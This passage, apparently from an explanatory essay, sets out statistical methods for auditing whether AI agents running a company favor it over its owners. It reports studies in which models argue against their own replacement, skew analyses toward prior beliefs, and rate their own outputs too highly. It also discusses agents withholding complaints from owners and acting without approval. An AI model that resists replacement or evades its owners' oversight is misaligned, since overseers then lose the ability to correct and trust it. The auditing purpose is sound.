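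Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance rather than bias. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer half varied more than the shorter half, with similar accuracy. Model size had a less consistent effect, with larger models varying less on easy questions and often more on the hardest. Averaging several o4-mini answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged but left bias unchanged.

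Some researchers conclude that capable AI systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. If so, most organizations run by AI agents would show disagreements in both directions, with little lean. But the evidence for that conclusion is disputed.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, ran the researchers' code on made-up answers. A model that answers correctly 8 times out of 9 gets an error-incoherence of 1.000, because its few errors are all departures from its usual answer. One that gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 gets 0.125. The measure can therefore rise as models become more accurate, even if they change their answers less often. On the original data for three model families, four other measures of inconsistency all fell from the smallest model to the largest. *Anthropic’s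 “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure rates a model as highly incoherent if its variance is tiny and its bias even smaller, though nobody would call such a model a mess. A reply on behalf of the "Hot Mess" paper agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications and suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency".

The finding about reasoning length also has a rival explanation. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer choices than a short one, so the scatter may come from the questions. This seems especially likely for gap decisions, where a long enough note can justify either keeping a surplus or paying it out.

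A larger limitation for a reviewer is that the method needs a correct answer to measure against. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about open-ended goals. A gap decision has several defensible answers, and the re-deciders' choice is only a stand-in for the correct one. Graham and colleagues also point out that a perfectly coherent agent will vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. They tested frontier models on 175 questions chosen to exclude both cases, and the models took the same position in all 20 attempts on 71% to 94% of them. Gap decisions are ambiguous almost by definition, so a lot of scatter between runs doesn't mean the agent is defective.

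### From the count to a probability

The tests so far give the chance of the data if the agents are faithful. Owners usually want the reverse, the chance that the agents lean given the data. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the record is if the agents lean than if they don't. For a supposed rate p against a baseline b it is

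(p / b)^k × ((1 − p) / (1 − b))^(n−k).

Take p as 65%. Against even odds, the company's record gives 1.3^130 × 0.7^70, or about 9,300. Against 60%, it gives about 2.9.

If an owner initially put the chance of a lean at 5%, the prior odds were 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 9,300 gives about 490 to 1, a probability above 99%. Multiplying them by 2.9 gives about 0.15 to 1, or 13%. Both results use the same 200 decisions, so the change of baseline alone moves the probability from 13% to above 99%.

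Even the 13% is too generous to the suspicion. The reviewer took 65% from the record itself, and no other rate would have made the record look more probable. Fixing the alternative in advance, or spreading it evenly over a range, removes the advantage:

| Supposed rate | Baseline | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lean, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, taken from the record | 50% | 9,300 | Over 99% |
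| 65%, taken from the record | 60% | 2.9 | 13% |
| 70%, fixed in advance | 50% | 2,900 | Over 99% |
| 70%, fixed in advance | 60% | 0.9 | Just under 5% |
| Anything from 60% to 80% | 60% | 1.1 | About 6% |

The fourth row equals the gambler's 91 cents because her winnings are a likelihood ratio. A rate of 70% would have produced more self-favoring answers than the company gave, so the baseline explains the record slightly better.

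Dependence among the decisions also shrinks these ratios. A rough correction divides the logarithm of the ratio by the design effect. With a design effect of 3.7, the ratio of 9,300 falls to about 12, and the owner who started at 5% ends at 38%. So if the 200 decisions came from twenty policies, even someone who insists on even odds as the baseline should not be nearly certain.

The starting 5% is an illustration. An owner who began at 20%, perhaps because the same model had leaned at another company, would end at 42% with the same ratio of 2.9. The reviewer doesn't have to settle which starting point is right. If the reviewer reports the likelihood ratio, with the rate and baseline behind it, each owner can apply it to their own starting point.

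## Comparing like cases

Whether the delivery company's 130 self-favoring resolutions look worrying or ordinary depends on a baseline that outsiders had to estimate. Comparing like cases avoids much of this difficulty because it uses the organization's own stated reasons as the standard. Like cases are decisions that match on every factor the organization cites but differ in whether the organization benefits.

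Suppose an insurer refunds part of a bill that the company paid. The agents keep the money in the company's account, explaining that a refund belongs to whoever paid the bill. A month later, a refund arrives for a bill that the owners paid themselves. The agents keep that in the company's account too, explaining that the company handles refunds. A reviewer might approve either decision alone, but comparing them shows that the agents dropped their first rule when it favored the owners. The reviewer can see this without deciding which rule is better.

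### Reasons that apply to both sides

American courts make this comparison in jury selection. Each side's lawyers may strike some potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race. If the defense objects to the strike of a nonwhite juror, the prosecutor can usually offer an acceptable reason for that one strike, much as an agent can for any single unaddressed decision. Courts therefore check whether the reason applied equally to white jurors whom the prosecutor accepted.

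In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors seeking a death sentence had struck Billy Jean Fields, a Black man who firmly supported the death penalty, from the jury pool. They said he would not vote for death if the defendant could be rehabilitated. The U.S. Supreme Court found that this misdescribed his testimony, and that prosecutors' reasons for striking some Black jurors seemed to apply equally to some white jurors they had not struck.

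The U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) compares jurors in the same way. The state said it struck Carolyn Wright, who was Black, partly because she knew several defense witnesses, but the Court found that she was in a similar position to white jurors the state had kept. It also found that the state had questioned and investigated Black and white jurors very differently.

### Broad powers and narrow limits

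Inconsistent organizations typically read a clause broadly when it gives them power and narrowly when it limits that power. For example, the owners' instructions might let the agents skip approval for a contract in an emergency, and also require them to report any emergency the same day. When a van breaks down, the agents call it an emergency and hire a replacement for six months without approval. But they don't report it that day, reasoning that breakdowns are too common to count as emergencies.

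Readings are harder to judge when they concern different clauses. The agents might treat the target for punctual delivery as permission to rent a second depot, since the owners must have wanted whatever punctuality requires. They might then decide that "new contract" leaves out renewals because that is what the words say. Lawyers recognize both interpreting a rule by its purpose and interpreting it by its text. But an organization that interprets its powers by their purpose and its limits by their text will gain from both.

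Readers with nothing to gain also differ in how broadly they read rules, though. In tests of five judge models, He and colleagues picked out exchanges on which a broad and a narrow reading of a rule gave opposite verdicts, then checked which verdict each model reached without guidance. Broad readings entirely dominated for a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, but most models gave a narrow reading to a rule against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions.

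A reviewer should therefore have people with no stake read the same two clauses. If they read the delivery target broadly in 7 of 10 test cases and the approval rule broadly in 6 of 10, while the agents do so in 9 and 2, the agents differ from them in the company's favor on both clauses. That is better evidence than the difference between 9 and 2 alone.

### Matching the cases

The reviewer starts with the reasons the agents wrote down when they made each decision. Later explanations are less useful because agents who know about the review can fit them to the record. The reviewer then rewrites each reason as a general rule, such as "a refund goes to whoever paid the bill".

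Next, the reviewer searches the record for every case the rule covers, including those where the agents gave a different reason or none. Searching only for cases that cite the rule would miss those where the agents did not apply it.

Each pair contains one case in which following the rule benefits the organization and one in which it benefits the owners. The two cases should match on everything else the agents cited in either one, such as the sum involved or the urgency. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes should choose the pairs, using each decision only once.

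Some decisions will have no match because the stated reason is too vague. "In the best interests of the business" could be given for any decision, so the reviewer can't turn it into a rule. The reviewer should report how many decisions rest on reasons like this, since comparing cases can't reveal contradictions in an organization that never gives a specific reason.

### McNemar's test

At the invented company, the reviewer finds 60 pairs, which use 120 of the 200 decisions:

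| | Followed the rule when the owners gained | Did not follow it when the owners gained |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule when the company gained | 26 | 20 |
| Did not follow it when the company gained | 4 | 10 |

In 36 pairs, the agents treated both cases alike, either following the rule twice or ignoring it twice. In the other 24, they treated the cases differently. The difference favored the company in 20 of those pairs and the owners in four.

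McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses only the 24 pairs that differ. If it makes no difference to the agents who gains, each of these pairs is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin flip. With b pairs in the organization's favor and c against it, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 4)² / 24 ≈ 10.7.

Its square root, about 3.3, is the number of standard deviations from an even split. For a number of pairs this small, the exact binomial test is safer. Its two-sided probability is

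2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024 + 10,626) / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.0015.

The plain count for the same company was only 1.4 standard deviations above the re-deciders' baseline. The pairs give a clearer result because matching removes most of the variation in the merits. Matching also sets the baseline at one half, which would be a poor assumption for gap decisions in general. An agent that treats both cases in a pair alike gives exactly one self-favoring answer, whichever rule it follows, so consistent agents would have given 60 such answers in these 120 decisions. The company's agents gave 36 + (2 × 20) = 76.

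The agents followed their own rules in 46 of 60 cases (77%) when the company gained and in 30 of 60 (50%) when the owners gained. The owners may find these simpler rates more useful than the test.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 24 inconsistent choices came from 12 policies that the agents each applied twice, there are only 12 independent disagreements, split 10 to 2, and the probability rises to about 4%. With only five disagreements, the two-sided probability is 6% even if all of them favor the organization, so the reviewer needs at least six to get below the usual 5%.

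### Correcting only the convenient errors

Auditors make a simple version of this comparison. They tell a company's managers about errors in the accounts, and the managers decide which to correct. The PCAOB's standard on evaluating audit results (paragraph .25) lists selective correction as a form of management bias, for example, correcting errors that understate earnings but not those that overstate them.

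Each item on such a list needs correcting for the same reason, that the figure is wrong. Auditors looking for bias in estimates have to judge which amount the evidence best supports, but here the auditor and the managers already know the right figure. The standard tells auditors to find out why managers left an error alone. If the managers say it was too small to matter, the auditor can compare its size with that of the errors they did fix.

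The delivery company's reviewer could do the same with billing errors. Suppose the reviewer gives the agents sixteen errors, all between $200 and $500. Eight left the company short and eight left the owners short. If the agents fix seven of the errors that hurt the company and only two of those that hurt the owners, the size of the errors can't explain the difference.

Paragraph .25 also covers managers who respond to an auditor's list of errors by finding new adjustments that offset them. The auditor then has to ask why nobody noticed the errors behind the new adjustments earlier. Similarly, agents who learn that the company owes its owners $4,000 might search the files and find a forgotten $3,900 claim against the owners. The claim may be valid, but the agents could have looked for it at any time that year.

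### How people change their reasons

Psychologists have used similar comparisons to study motives that people prefer to hide. In a 1979 experiment, Snyder and colleagues let people choose between two places to watch a film, one of them next to a person with a disability. Sometimes both places showed the same film, and sometimes they showed different films. People avoided the disabled person more often when the films were different. Anyone who did so could say they wanted to see the other film, and for any one person this might have been true. The researchers could detect the avoidance only by comparing the two situations.

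If organizations behave the same way, they will favor themselves mostly in cases that offer a respectable excuse, which are also the cases reviewers are most likely to approve.

People can also keep the same criteria but change how much each one counts. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions in which participants made choices biased by race or gender and justified them by inflating the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications. Someone who wants to hire a man, for example, can say that experience matters most when he has more of it, and that education matters most when he has more of that. Both criteria are reasonable, so a single hiring decision won't reveal the bias. The researchers argue that this lets people appear unbiased to themselves as well as to others. A decision-maker's sincere explanation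 is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason determined the choice.

To catch this kind of reweighting, the reviewer needs pairs of cases in which the criteria conflict. If the agents choose suppliers on price and reliability, the supplier that suits the company should be cheaper but less reliable in one case, and more reliable but more expensive in the other.

### Motivated reasoning in AI agents

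*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested whether AI agents analyze the same numbers differently when the labels change. The study used four agents and 1,800 runs on questions about medicine, elections and war. In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented patient records and had to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Depending on the run, the labels called the exposure drinking alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "exposure X". Beforehand, all four agents had rated alcohol as a likely cause of this cancer and vaccination as the least likely of the three.

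In these data, the exposure did cause cancer. An agent could make the effect shrink or disappear by adjusting for doctor visits and medicines recorded after the exposure, which is a mistake if the exposure can influence them. Claude Opus 4.8 based its final answer on this flawed adjustment in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs. GLM-5.2 did so in 40% and 72%.

All four agents also kept working longer when the correct analysis gave a result they didn't expect. After first running that analysis, Opus 4.8 ran an average of 1.1 more commands if the label was alcohol and 4.5 more if it was vaccination.

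An innocent explanation is that the agents thought later doctor visits should be treated differently for vaccines. To check this, Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure had no effect and the flawed adjustment created a false one. Agents with a fixed view about vaccines would have kept making the adjustment mainly in the vaccine runs. Instead, GLM-5.2 relied on it in 20% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash also switched. It relied on the adjustment in 0% of alcohol runs and 8% of vaccine runs with the first dataset, and in 12% and 0% with the second. Opus 4.8 didn't rely on it in either case.

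Yang considers it well supported that the agents' conclusions follow their prior beliefs, but calls the evidence for motivated reasoning (a biased search for a preferred answer) only "suggestive". The pattern was clearest in the medical task and weaker in the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. The labels affected its answers about elections, but it never based its final medical answer on the flawed adjustment. The data were synthetic, and nobody questioned the agents' choices while they worked, though a knowledgeable user might have.

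None of these agents stood to gain from either answer, so the study is about protecting beliefs rather than interests. It still gives the reviewer a second thing to measure besides the final decision, which is how thoroughly the agents investigated before deciding. Agents who get three legal opinions before paying the owners, but none before keeping the money, are investigating unequally, as Mississippi did with jurors in the case where the Court objected.

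Clearer instructions may narrow the gap between like cases. In 100% of the alcohol runs but only 12% of the vaccine runs, GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure caused cancer. This 88-point gap fell to 72 points when Yang told the model exactly what to estimate, and to 54 when the files also made clear which measurements came after the exposure.

### Replaying a decision with the beneficiary exchanged

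The reviewer can have AI agents decide the same case again instead of waiting for a similar one. Suppose the delivery company shares a loading bay with a warehouse that its owners run separately, and someone damages the bay. The warehouse owns the bay, and the agents decide that the owner of a thing pays for its repair. The reviewer then swaps the two businesses throughout the file, so that the delivery company owns the bay, and runs the case again. If the agents now decide that whoever uses a thing most should pay, they have changed their rule when the old one would have made the delivery company pay.

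Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used this design on 23 language models. They told a model it was the software a company currently used, showed it test scores for itself and a proposed replacement, and asked whether the company should switch. They then told the same model it was the replacement and showed it the same scores. The replacement always scored better on average, by up to five percentage points. Across 1,000 scenarios, they counted how often a model recommended keeping the current software when told it was the current software, but switching when told it was the replacement.

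Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their position to favor themselves in more than 40% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Reversals in the other direction, where a model argued against itself in both roles, were extremely rare, so random inconsistency can't explain the result.

The reversals were most common when the replacement was less than two points better and either choice was easy to defend. Models playing the old software often cited switching costs or operational risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned. When they played the replacement, they dismissed those costs and called the same small improvement a critical advantage.

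Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as outsiders. These verdicts usually matched the ones the models gave in the replacement role. For the models that reversed most, the outsider verdicts matched those given in the old software's role only weakly or not at all. Most of the distortion therefore came from models resisting replacement, though as outsiders they also tended to keep the old software when the gap was small. The researchers note that they measured choices, not motives. A model might resist replacement because it is playing the role it was given.

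### What makes a replay unlike the original

An agent may notice that it is being tested. Migliarini and colleagues added the sentence "This is an evaluation" to the instructions of two versions of Qwen3-30B. The version that reasons at length before answering reversed itself in 19.7% of scenarios, down from 33.2%, while the other version hardly changed. The 13.5-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of the original test (14.9 points), so it could be due to chance. A reviewer should still avoid replay files that look like tests.

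In the original case, the agents also had months of earlier messages, including their own decisions, and worked with other agents, while a replay may give a single agent a tidy file. The company may have changed models since. The reviewer should therefore replay the original file unchanged about ten times before exchanging anything. If the agents made the warehouse pay in the real case but it pays in only five of the ten replays, the replay doesn't reproduce the original conditions well. The reviewer should then compare the exchanged version with those ten replays, not with the original decision.

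Swapping the parties can also change the merits of a case. A delivery company that runs out of cash stops delivering parcels, while its owners may be in no danger of running out. If the agents keep a surplus for the company but wouldn't keep it for the owners, the reason may be this difference in need. Replays work best for disputes in which the parties' needs don't matter, such as who should pay for a damaged loading bay.

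### Whether any two cases are alike

Organizations usually answer a comparison by pointing to a difference between the cases. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Flowers*, Justice Thomas accused the majority of almost entirely ignoring the state's race-neutral reasons for striking Wright and four other Black jurors. Two of the five knew the defendant's family and had been sued by a furniture store connected to the case. Another had apparently lied about working with the defendant's sister.

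If the cases had to be identical, no comparison would succeed. In *Miller-El*, the Court acknowledged some differences between Fields and the white jurors but found them "far from significant". For gap decisions, a difference should count if the agents relied on it at the time. If they point it out only afterward, the reviewer can treat it as a rule and check whether the rest of the record follows it. For example, agents who say the second refund was different because it arrived by check should have treated other checks differently too.

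Some differences between cases will go unnoticed, so the reviewer should also calculate how large their effect would have to be to change the conclusion. The test assumes that the company's 24 inconsistent pairs would split evenly if it were not favoring itself. If hidden but legitimate differences would lead about 63% of such pairs to favor the company, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The owners can then ask whether anything they know about the business could have that large an effect.

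The comparison does not have to be sufficient evidence on its own. In *Flowers*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the comparison of Wright with white jurors as one of four facts, and declined to decide whether any one of them alone would have been enough.

### Ordinary inconsistency

People and models contradict themselves without any motive, so a record of this size will probably contain a few inconsistent pairs. McNemar's test allows for this, because careless inconsistency should favor and disfavor the company equally often. With 24 inconsistent pairs, carelessness would produce 12 in the company's favor, give or take two or three.

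Timing can bias the comparison. Suppose most of the cases in which the company gained came early in the year, and the agents then moved to a new model that follows its own rules less reliably. The pairs would lean toward the company even if neither model favored it. The reviewer can prevent this by pairing decisions from the same months, or can at least check that the cases in which the owners gained don't mostly come later.

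Inconsistency is worth reporting even when it favors neither side. The company's agents treated like cases differently in 40% of the pairs, so their written reasons don't reliably predict what they will do next.

### Organizations that never contradict themselves

An organization can apply its rules consistently and still favor itself in every decision if the rules themselves favor it. For example, agents might keep every surplus because winters are expensive. That reason never supports paying the owners, so there is no case where it would have favored them to compare against. The agents favored themselves when they adopted the rule, so comparing cases decided under it can't reveal the bias.

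Consistency can also come from yielding too easily. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest reversal rate in the software test, but when Migliarini and colleagues used real models' published scores, it agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores. An organization that yielded this easily would pass a test for self-favoring but still serve its owners badly.

The delivery company's 80 unmatched decisions therefore need separate treatment. Of these, 54 (68%) favored the company, but the owners can't tell from the matched pairs whether that is too many. The reviewer has to get a baseline from the re-deciders for these cases alone, and ask them whether they would have adopted the agents' rules.

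## Telling competence from self-interest

A rule of keeping every surplus always favors the delivery company, but it might still be a good rule. If the company could earn more with a spare $100,000 than the owners could earn elsewhere, agents working purely for the owners would also keep the money. A reviewer who finds that decisions tend to favor the organization therefore has to ask whether this reflects self-interest or competence.

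### How two organizations can produce the same record

Let c be the yearly return the owners would get on a sum of money if the company kept it, and e the return they would get if it went elsewhere. A faithful agent keeps the money when c is greater than e. A self-interested agent adds a bonus, s, to any option that benefits the organization, so it keeps the money when

c + s > e.

Suppose two companies each make 100 decisions about whether to keep money. The first has faithful agents and excellent management, and c is greater than e in 72 cases. At the second, c is greater than e in only 60 cases, but the bonus makes c + s greater than e in another 12. Both companies keep the money 72 times. The record shows only whether c + s was greater than e, so the reviewer can't tell a high c from a positive s without measuring the returns separately.

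The bonus resembles the "discrimination coefficients" in Becker's (1992) Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*. Becker uses them to count prejudice among the tastes that influence people's choices. Employees with such a taste may refuse to work under a woman even when the job pays well. A self-interested organization likewise gives up some of its owners' returns to keep money for itself.

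Competence and self-interest are hardest to tell apart when the agents gain resources, because resources help with almost any goal. More cash and vans will help whether the owners want punctual deliveries or a better price when they sell the business, so the agents can give a respectable reason for every gain. But an organization pursuing a goal its owners never chose would want the same cash and vans.

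### Why skill is a weaker excuse for less oversight

If the agents keep $20,000 too much, owners who see the accounts can take it back the next year. But if the agents stop passing on complaints, the owners don't know that anything needs correcting, including mistakes about money.

Checking is less valuable when the manager is more skilled. Suppose that reading the full accounts costs the owners $400 of their time a year, and that catching a serious mistake early saves $30,000. If an ordinary manager makes such a mistake one year in ten, reading the accounts is worth $3,000 a year. If a better manager makes half as many mistakes, reading them is worth $1,500, still far more than $400. A short report would be the better choice only if the manager made a serious mistake less than once in 75 years, and owners who read only short reports can't know whether their manager is that good.

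Decisions to act autonomously can reflect either competence or self-interest. Skilled agents who act without asking save time, and they usually choose what the owners would have chosen. The owners lose the chance to refuse in advance, but they can often reverse a decision once they hear about it. AI agents also tend to act without asking when their organization gains nothing, so some of these decisions may reflect neither skill nor self-interest.

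The invented company favored itself in 72% of resource decisions, 60% of autonomy decisions and 55% of oversight decisions, and it would be natural to worry about them in that order. But that order assumes the 60% baseline applies equally to all three. Suppose instead that the re-deciders chose the self-favoring answer in 68% of resource cases and only 40% of oversight cases:

| Kind of decision | Self-favoring | Expected at 60% throughout | Expected with separate baselines |
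|---|---|---|---|
| Resources (100) | 72 | 60 | 68 |
| Autonomy (60) | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Oversight (40) | 22 | 24 | 16 |
| All (200) | 130 | 120 | 120 |

The total excess is still ten, but most of it has shifted between categories. The resource decisions are now only 0.9 standard deviations above their baseline. The oversight decisions have the lowest share of self-favoring answers, but they are now the most suspicious, at 1.9 standard deviations above their baseline, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

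### Scoring quality independently

Developers often use AI models to grade the work of other AI models, and they face the same confusion. A model that gives its own answers the highest marks may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two by having people score the same answers. In slightly simplified notation, their regression is

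rating = α + δ + βS + γ(own) + λ(family) + η + ε.

The rating is the score one AI judge gives to one answer. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it, such as another version of Claude.

| Term | Meaning for an AI judge | Equivalent at the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| α + δ | How generous this judge is in general | How readily the agents approve any spending |
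| βS | The human score, S, and how closely the judge follows it | Outsiders' score for a spending proposal |
| γ | Extra marks for the judge's own answers | Extra favor for the company's own proposals |
| λ | Extra marks for answers from related models | Extra favor for a supplier run by a related model |
| η | Whether marks run high or low on one quality, such as conciseness | Whether marks run high or low for one kind of spending |
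| ε | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained | The same |

In an illustration from the paper, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own. The answers are equally good, so the 0.25 difference is bias.

In the main test, nine models each answered 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained people scored each answer on up to six qualities, including completeness and helpfulness, and the nine models rated them too. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher ratings than their quality could explain. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness to the source material, where the human raters saw little difference between the models. Claude and GPT judges also favored answers from other models in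 their own family.

The biases were small, roughly 0.02, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bias of that size can change which of two strong models ranks higher.

The reviewer could use the same method on spending. Suppose the agents divide money between the delivery company and the owners' separate warehouse, and score each proposal out of ten. The company's proposals average 8 and the warehouse's average 6. Outsiders who don't know where the proposals came from give them averages of 7.5 and 6. If the agents' scores rise by 0.8 for each point of the outsiders' scores, quality explains 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points of the two-point gap, and the remaining 0.8 points are γ.

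This works only if the outsiders' scores are accurate. In *Play Favorites*, all three human raters agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, averaged only 0.28. Noisy scores remove too little of the real difference in quality, and the rest appears as favoritism in the regression. If half the variation in the outsiders' scores were noise, the estimated coefficient on those scores would shrink from 0.8 to about 0.4. Quality would then seem to explain only 0.6 points of the gap, and the apparent bias would grow from 0.8 to 1.4 points, so a skilled organization would look self-interested.

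Outsiders and agents may also have different tastes. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that if a judge likes long answers more than people do, researchers could mistake that preference for self-bias. They found similar results when they controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with scores from an unrelated family of models.

### The return on the last dollar

An organization that is good with money can still take too much of it. Suppose the agents have given $500,000 to the delivery company and $300,000 to the warehouse. The company's money earns 12% on average and the warehouse's earns 9%, so the company seems to deserve its larger share. But the best uses of money usually come first, and the averages hide what each extra $100,000 earned:

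| Amount | Delivery company | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 16% | 9% |
| Third | 12% | 8% |
| Fourth | 8% | 7% if spent |
| Fifth | 4% | |
| Average on money spent | 12% | 9% |

The last $100,000 earned 4% at the agents' own company and 8% at the warehouse, where another $100,000 would have earned 7%. Moving the company's last $100,000 to the warehouse would therefore have lost $4,000 a year and gained $7,000. By leaving it where it was, the agents favored their own company by at least three percentage points.

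After the move, the company's average return would rise to 14% and the warehouse's would fall to 8.5%. A reviewer who looked only at averages would see an even stronger case for giving the company more, even though it should now get no more.

Economists have used this reasoning to look for prejudice in police searches. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, followed Becker in treating prejudice as a taste. An officer with a taste for searching Black drivers would search them on weaker grounds, so the least promising searches of Black drivers would find drugs less often than those of white drivers.

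Researchers can't tell which searches were the least promising, because they don't know everything the officer saw. In the model that Knowles and colleagues built, they don't need to. A driver gains u by carrying drugs without being searched and loses j if searched. If q is the chance of a search, the driver is indifferent when (1 − q)u = qj, or

q = u / (u + j).

When police search one group more, its members carry drugs less often. This continues until the chance of finding drugs on any driver is just high enough for an officer to consider a search worthwhile. Unprejudiced officers apply the same threshold to every group, so their searches should succeed equally often for each, even if they search one group far more than another.

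In a working paper, Knowles and colleagues reported that police on Interstate 95 in Maryland found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers. They concluded from these similar rates that the large difference in how often police searched the two groups was consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers. Police found drugs in only 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers, which by the same reasoning is evidence of bias against them.

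Those results depended on the choice of searches. *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga, 2009) used all Maryland State Police searches, about two-thirds of them away from I-95. In the same years, searches of Black drivers succeeded 29% of the time and searches of white drivers 35%. Sanga suggests that police may have changed their behavior on I-95 in response to a racial profiling lawsuit about that road. Similarly, a reviewer who tests only the spending the owners already watch could clear an organization that takes too much everywhere else.

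The conclusion also depends on the model's assumptions. Dharmapala's follow-up, also called *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, allowed for drivers whom police never see and for two levels of offense. The same I-95 data were then consistent with either prejudice against Black men or no prejudice.

Comparing average success rates can mislead if drivers don't adjust their behavior, as *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) discusses in detail. Suppose officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. In an example from *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (2017), the white drivers above that threshold have a 75% chance and the Black drivers a 50% chance. Searches of Black drivers then succeed less often, even though officers apply the same rule to everyone. Comparing averages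 can also hide real bias, as it did with the delivery company's 12% and 9% averages.

The average return on a budget need not equal the return on its last dollar, so the reviewer has to measure the return on the last dollar directly. One way is to compare years with different budgets. If the company earned $56,000 on $400,000 one year and $60,000 on $500,000 the next, the extra $100,000 earned 4%. Feigenberg and Miller made a similar comparison between Texas highway troopers in *Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Cannot Be Justified by Efficiency*. Troopers who searched more often were no less likely to find contraband in a given search, which suggests that extra searches find contraband about as often as the average search.

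Comparing two years works only if they were otherwise alike, so a mild winter in one of them would spoil the comparison. The last purchase may also have been a spare van, which earns almost nothing until three other vans break down in the same week. The reviewer should ask whether the agents described it as a spare when they bought it. The method also needs a rate of return, so the reviewer can't use it to judge whether a short quarterly report was a good idea.

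### Changing who keeps the gain

Another approach is to hold skill constant and change who benefits. Estate agents, for example, sell their clients' houses and occasionally their own. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that houses owned by estate agents sold for 3.7% more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for observable differences.

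A real estate agent is as skilled at selling a client's house as their own, but has more to gain from a higher price on their own. On a $300,000 house, a price 3.7% higher brings in another $11,100. If the agent keeps a commission of 1.5%, waiting for that price earns them about $167 on a client's house and $11,100 on their own. Advising a client to accept the first reasonable offer is easy to defend in any single sale. The comparison is weaker evidence of self-interest if agents' own houses are better in ways the data don't show, or if agents are more patient sellers than their clients.

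American police forces offer a larger example. Many states let police keep part of the property they seize in drug cases. Baicker and Jacobson (2004), in *Finders Keepers*, found that counties often responded by cutting the police budget. What matters to the police is therefore the net share of each seized dollar that they keep:

net share = (1 − T) + (change in police budget per dollar seized),

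where T is the share that the law takes from them. If the law lets police keep 80 cents but the county then cuts their budget by 50 cents, the net share is 30 cents. Baicker and Jacobson found that police responded to the net share, seizing more when they really did keep the proceeds. Makowsky et al. (2019), in *To Serve and Collect*, found that seizures rose with local budget deficits where officials could more easily keep the revenue.

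The net share also matters for coding the delivery company's decisions. If the agents keep a $10,000 saving and the owners then cut next year's budget by $10,000, the company gains very little. A decision the coders marked as self-favoring may have been close to neutral.

The forfeiture studies don't show that the police did anything wrong, because lawmakers offered the money to get more drug enforcement. The Institute for Justice's *Does Forfeiture Work* (2021) describes critics who say the payments lead police to chase revenue instead of justice, and supporters who say the money helps fight more crime. It is easier to judge whether an organization did wrong in gap decisions, where the owners didn't offer it a reward for favoring itself.

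Suppose the delivery company puts savings on supplier contracts into its reserve for the first half of the year, and in July the owners start taking them instead. The agents ask for a discount at 18 of 20 renewals before the change and 11 of 20 afterward. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. Skill can't explain much of it either. Even at the average returns, a dollar becomes $1.12 after a year in the company and $1.09 at the warehouse. A dollar saved for the company is therefore worth less than 3% more, so a faithful agent would have pursued discounts almost as hard after the change.

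There are innocent explanations. The agents might have moved to a new model in July, or the later suppliers might have been known for never giving discounts. The owners can rule out both by deciding at random, for each contract, who keeps the saving. Another innocent explanation is that the company was close to running out of cash, which would give it good reason to try harder for money it keeps.

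A comparison with an outsider can rule out some local explanations. Rigney's *Opening the Black Box of Prior Authorization* studied how often American insurers refuse to approve treatment in advance, using figures that insurers first had to publish in 2026. UnitedHealthcare's parent company also owns Optum, which employs doctors. In UnitedHealthcare's private Medicare plans, each extra percentage point of local doctors employed by Optum was associated with a refusal rate 4.3 points lower. Humana, a rival insurer, showed no such relationship in the places its plans covered. If different patients in Optum's areas explained the pattern, it should have appeared at Humana too.

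Rigney considers the 4.3-point gap too large to be entirely an effect of ownership. Optum's medical groups may be making some refusals themselves, and those would not appear in UnitedHealthcare's figures. If so, the refusal rate looks lower partly because the organization's structure has changed which refusals are counted.

### When the organization keeps the score
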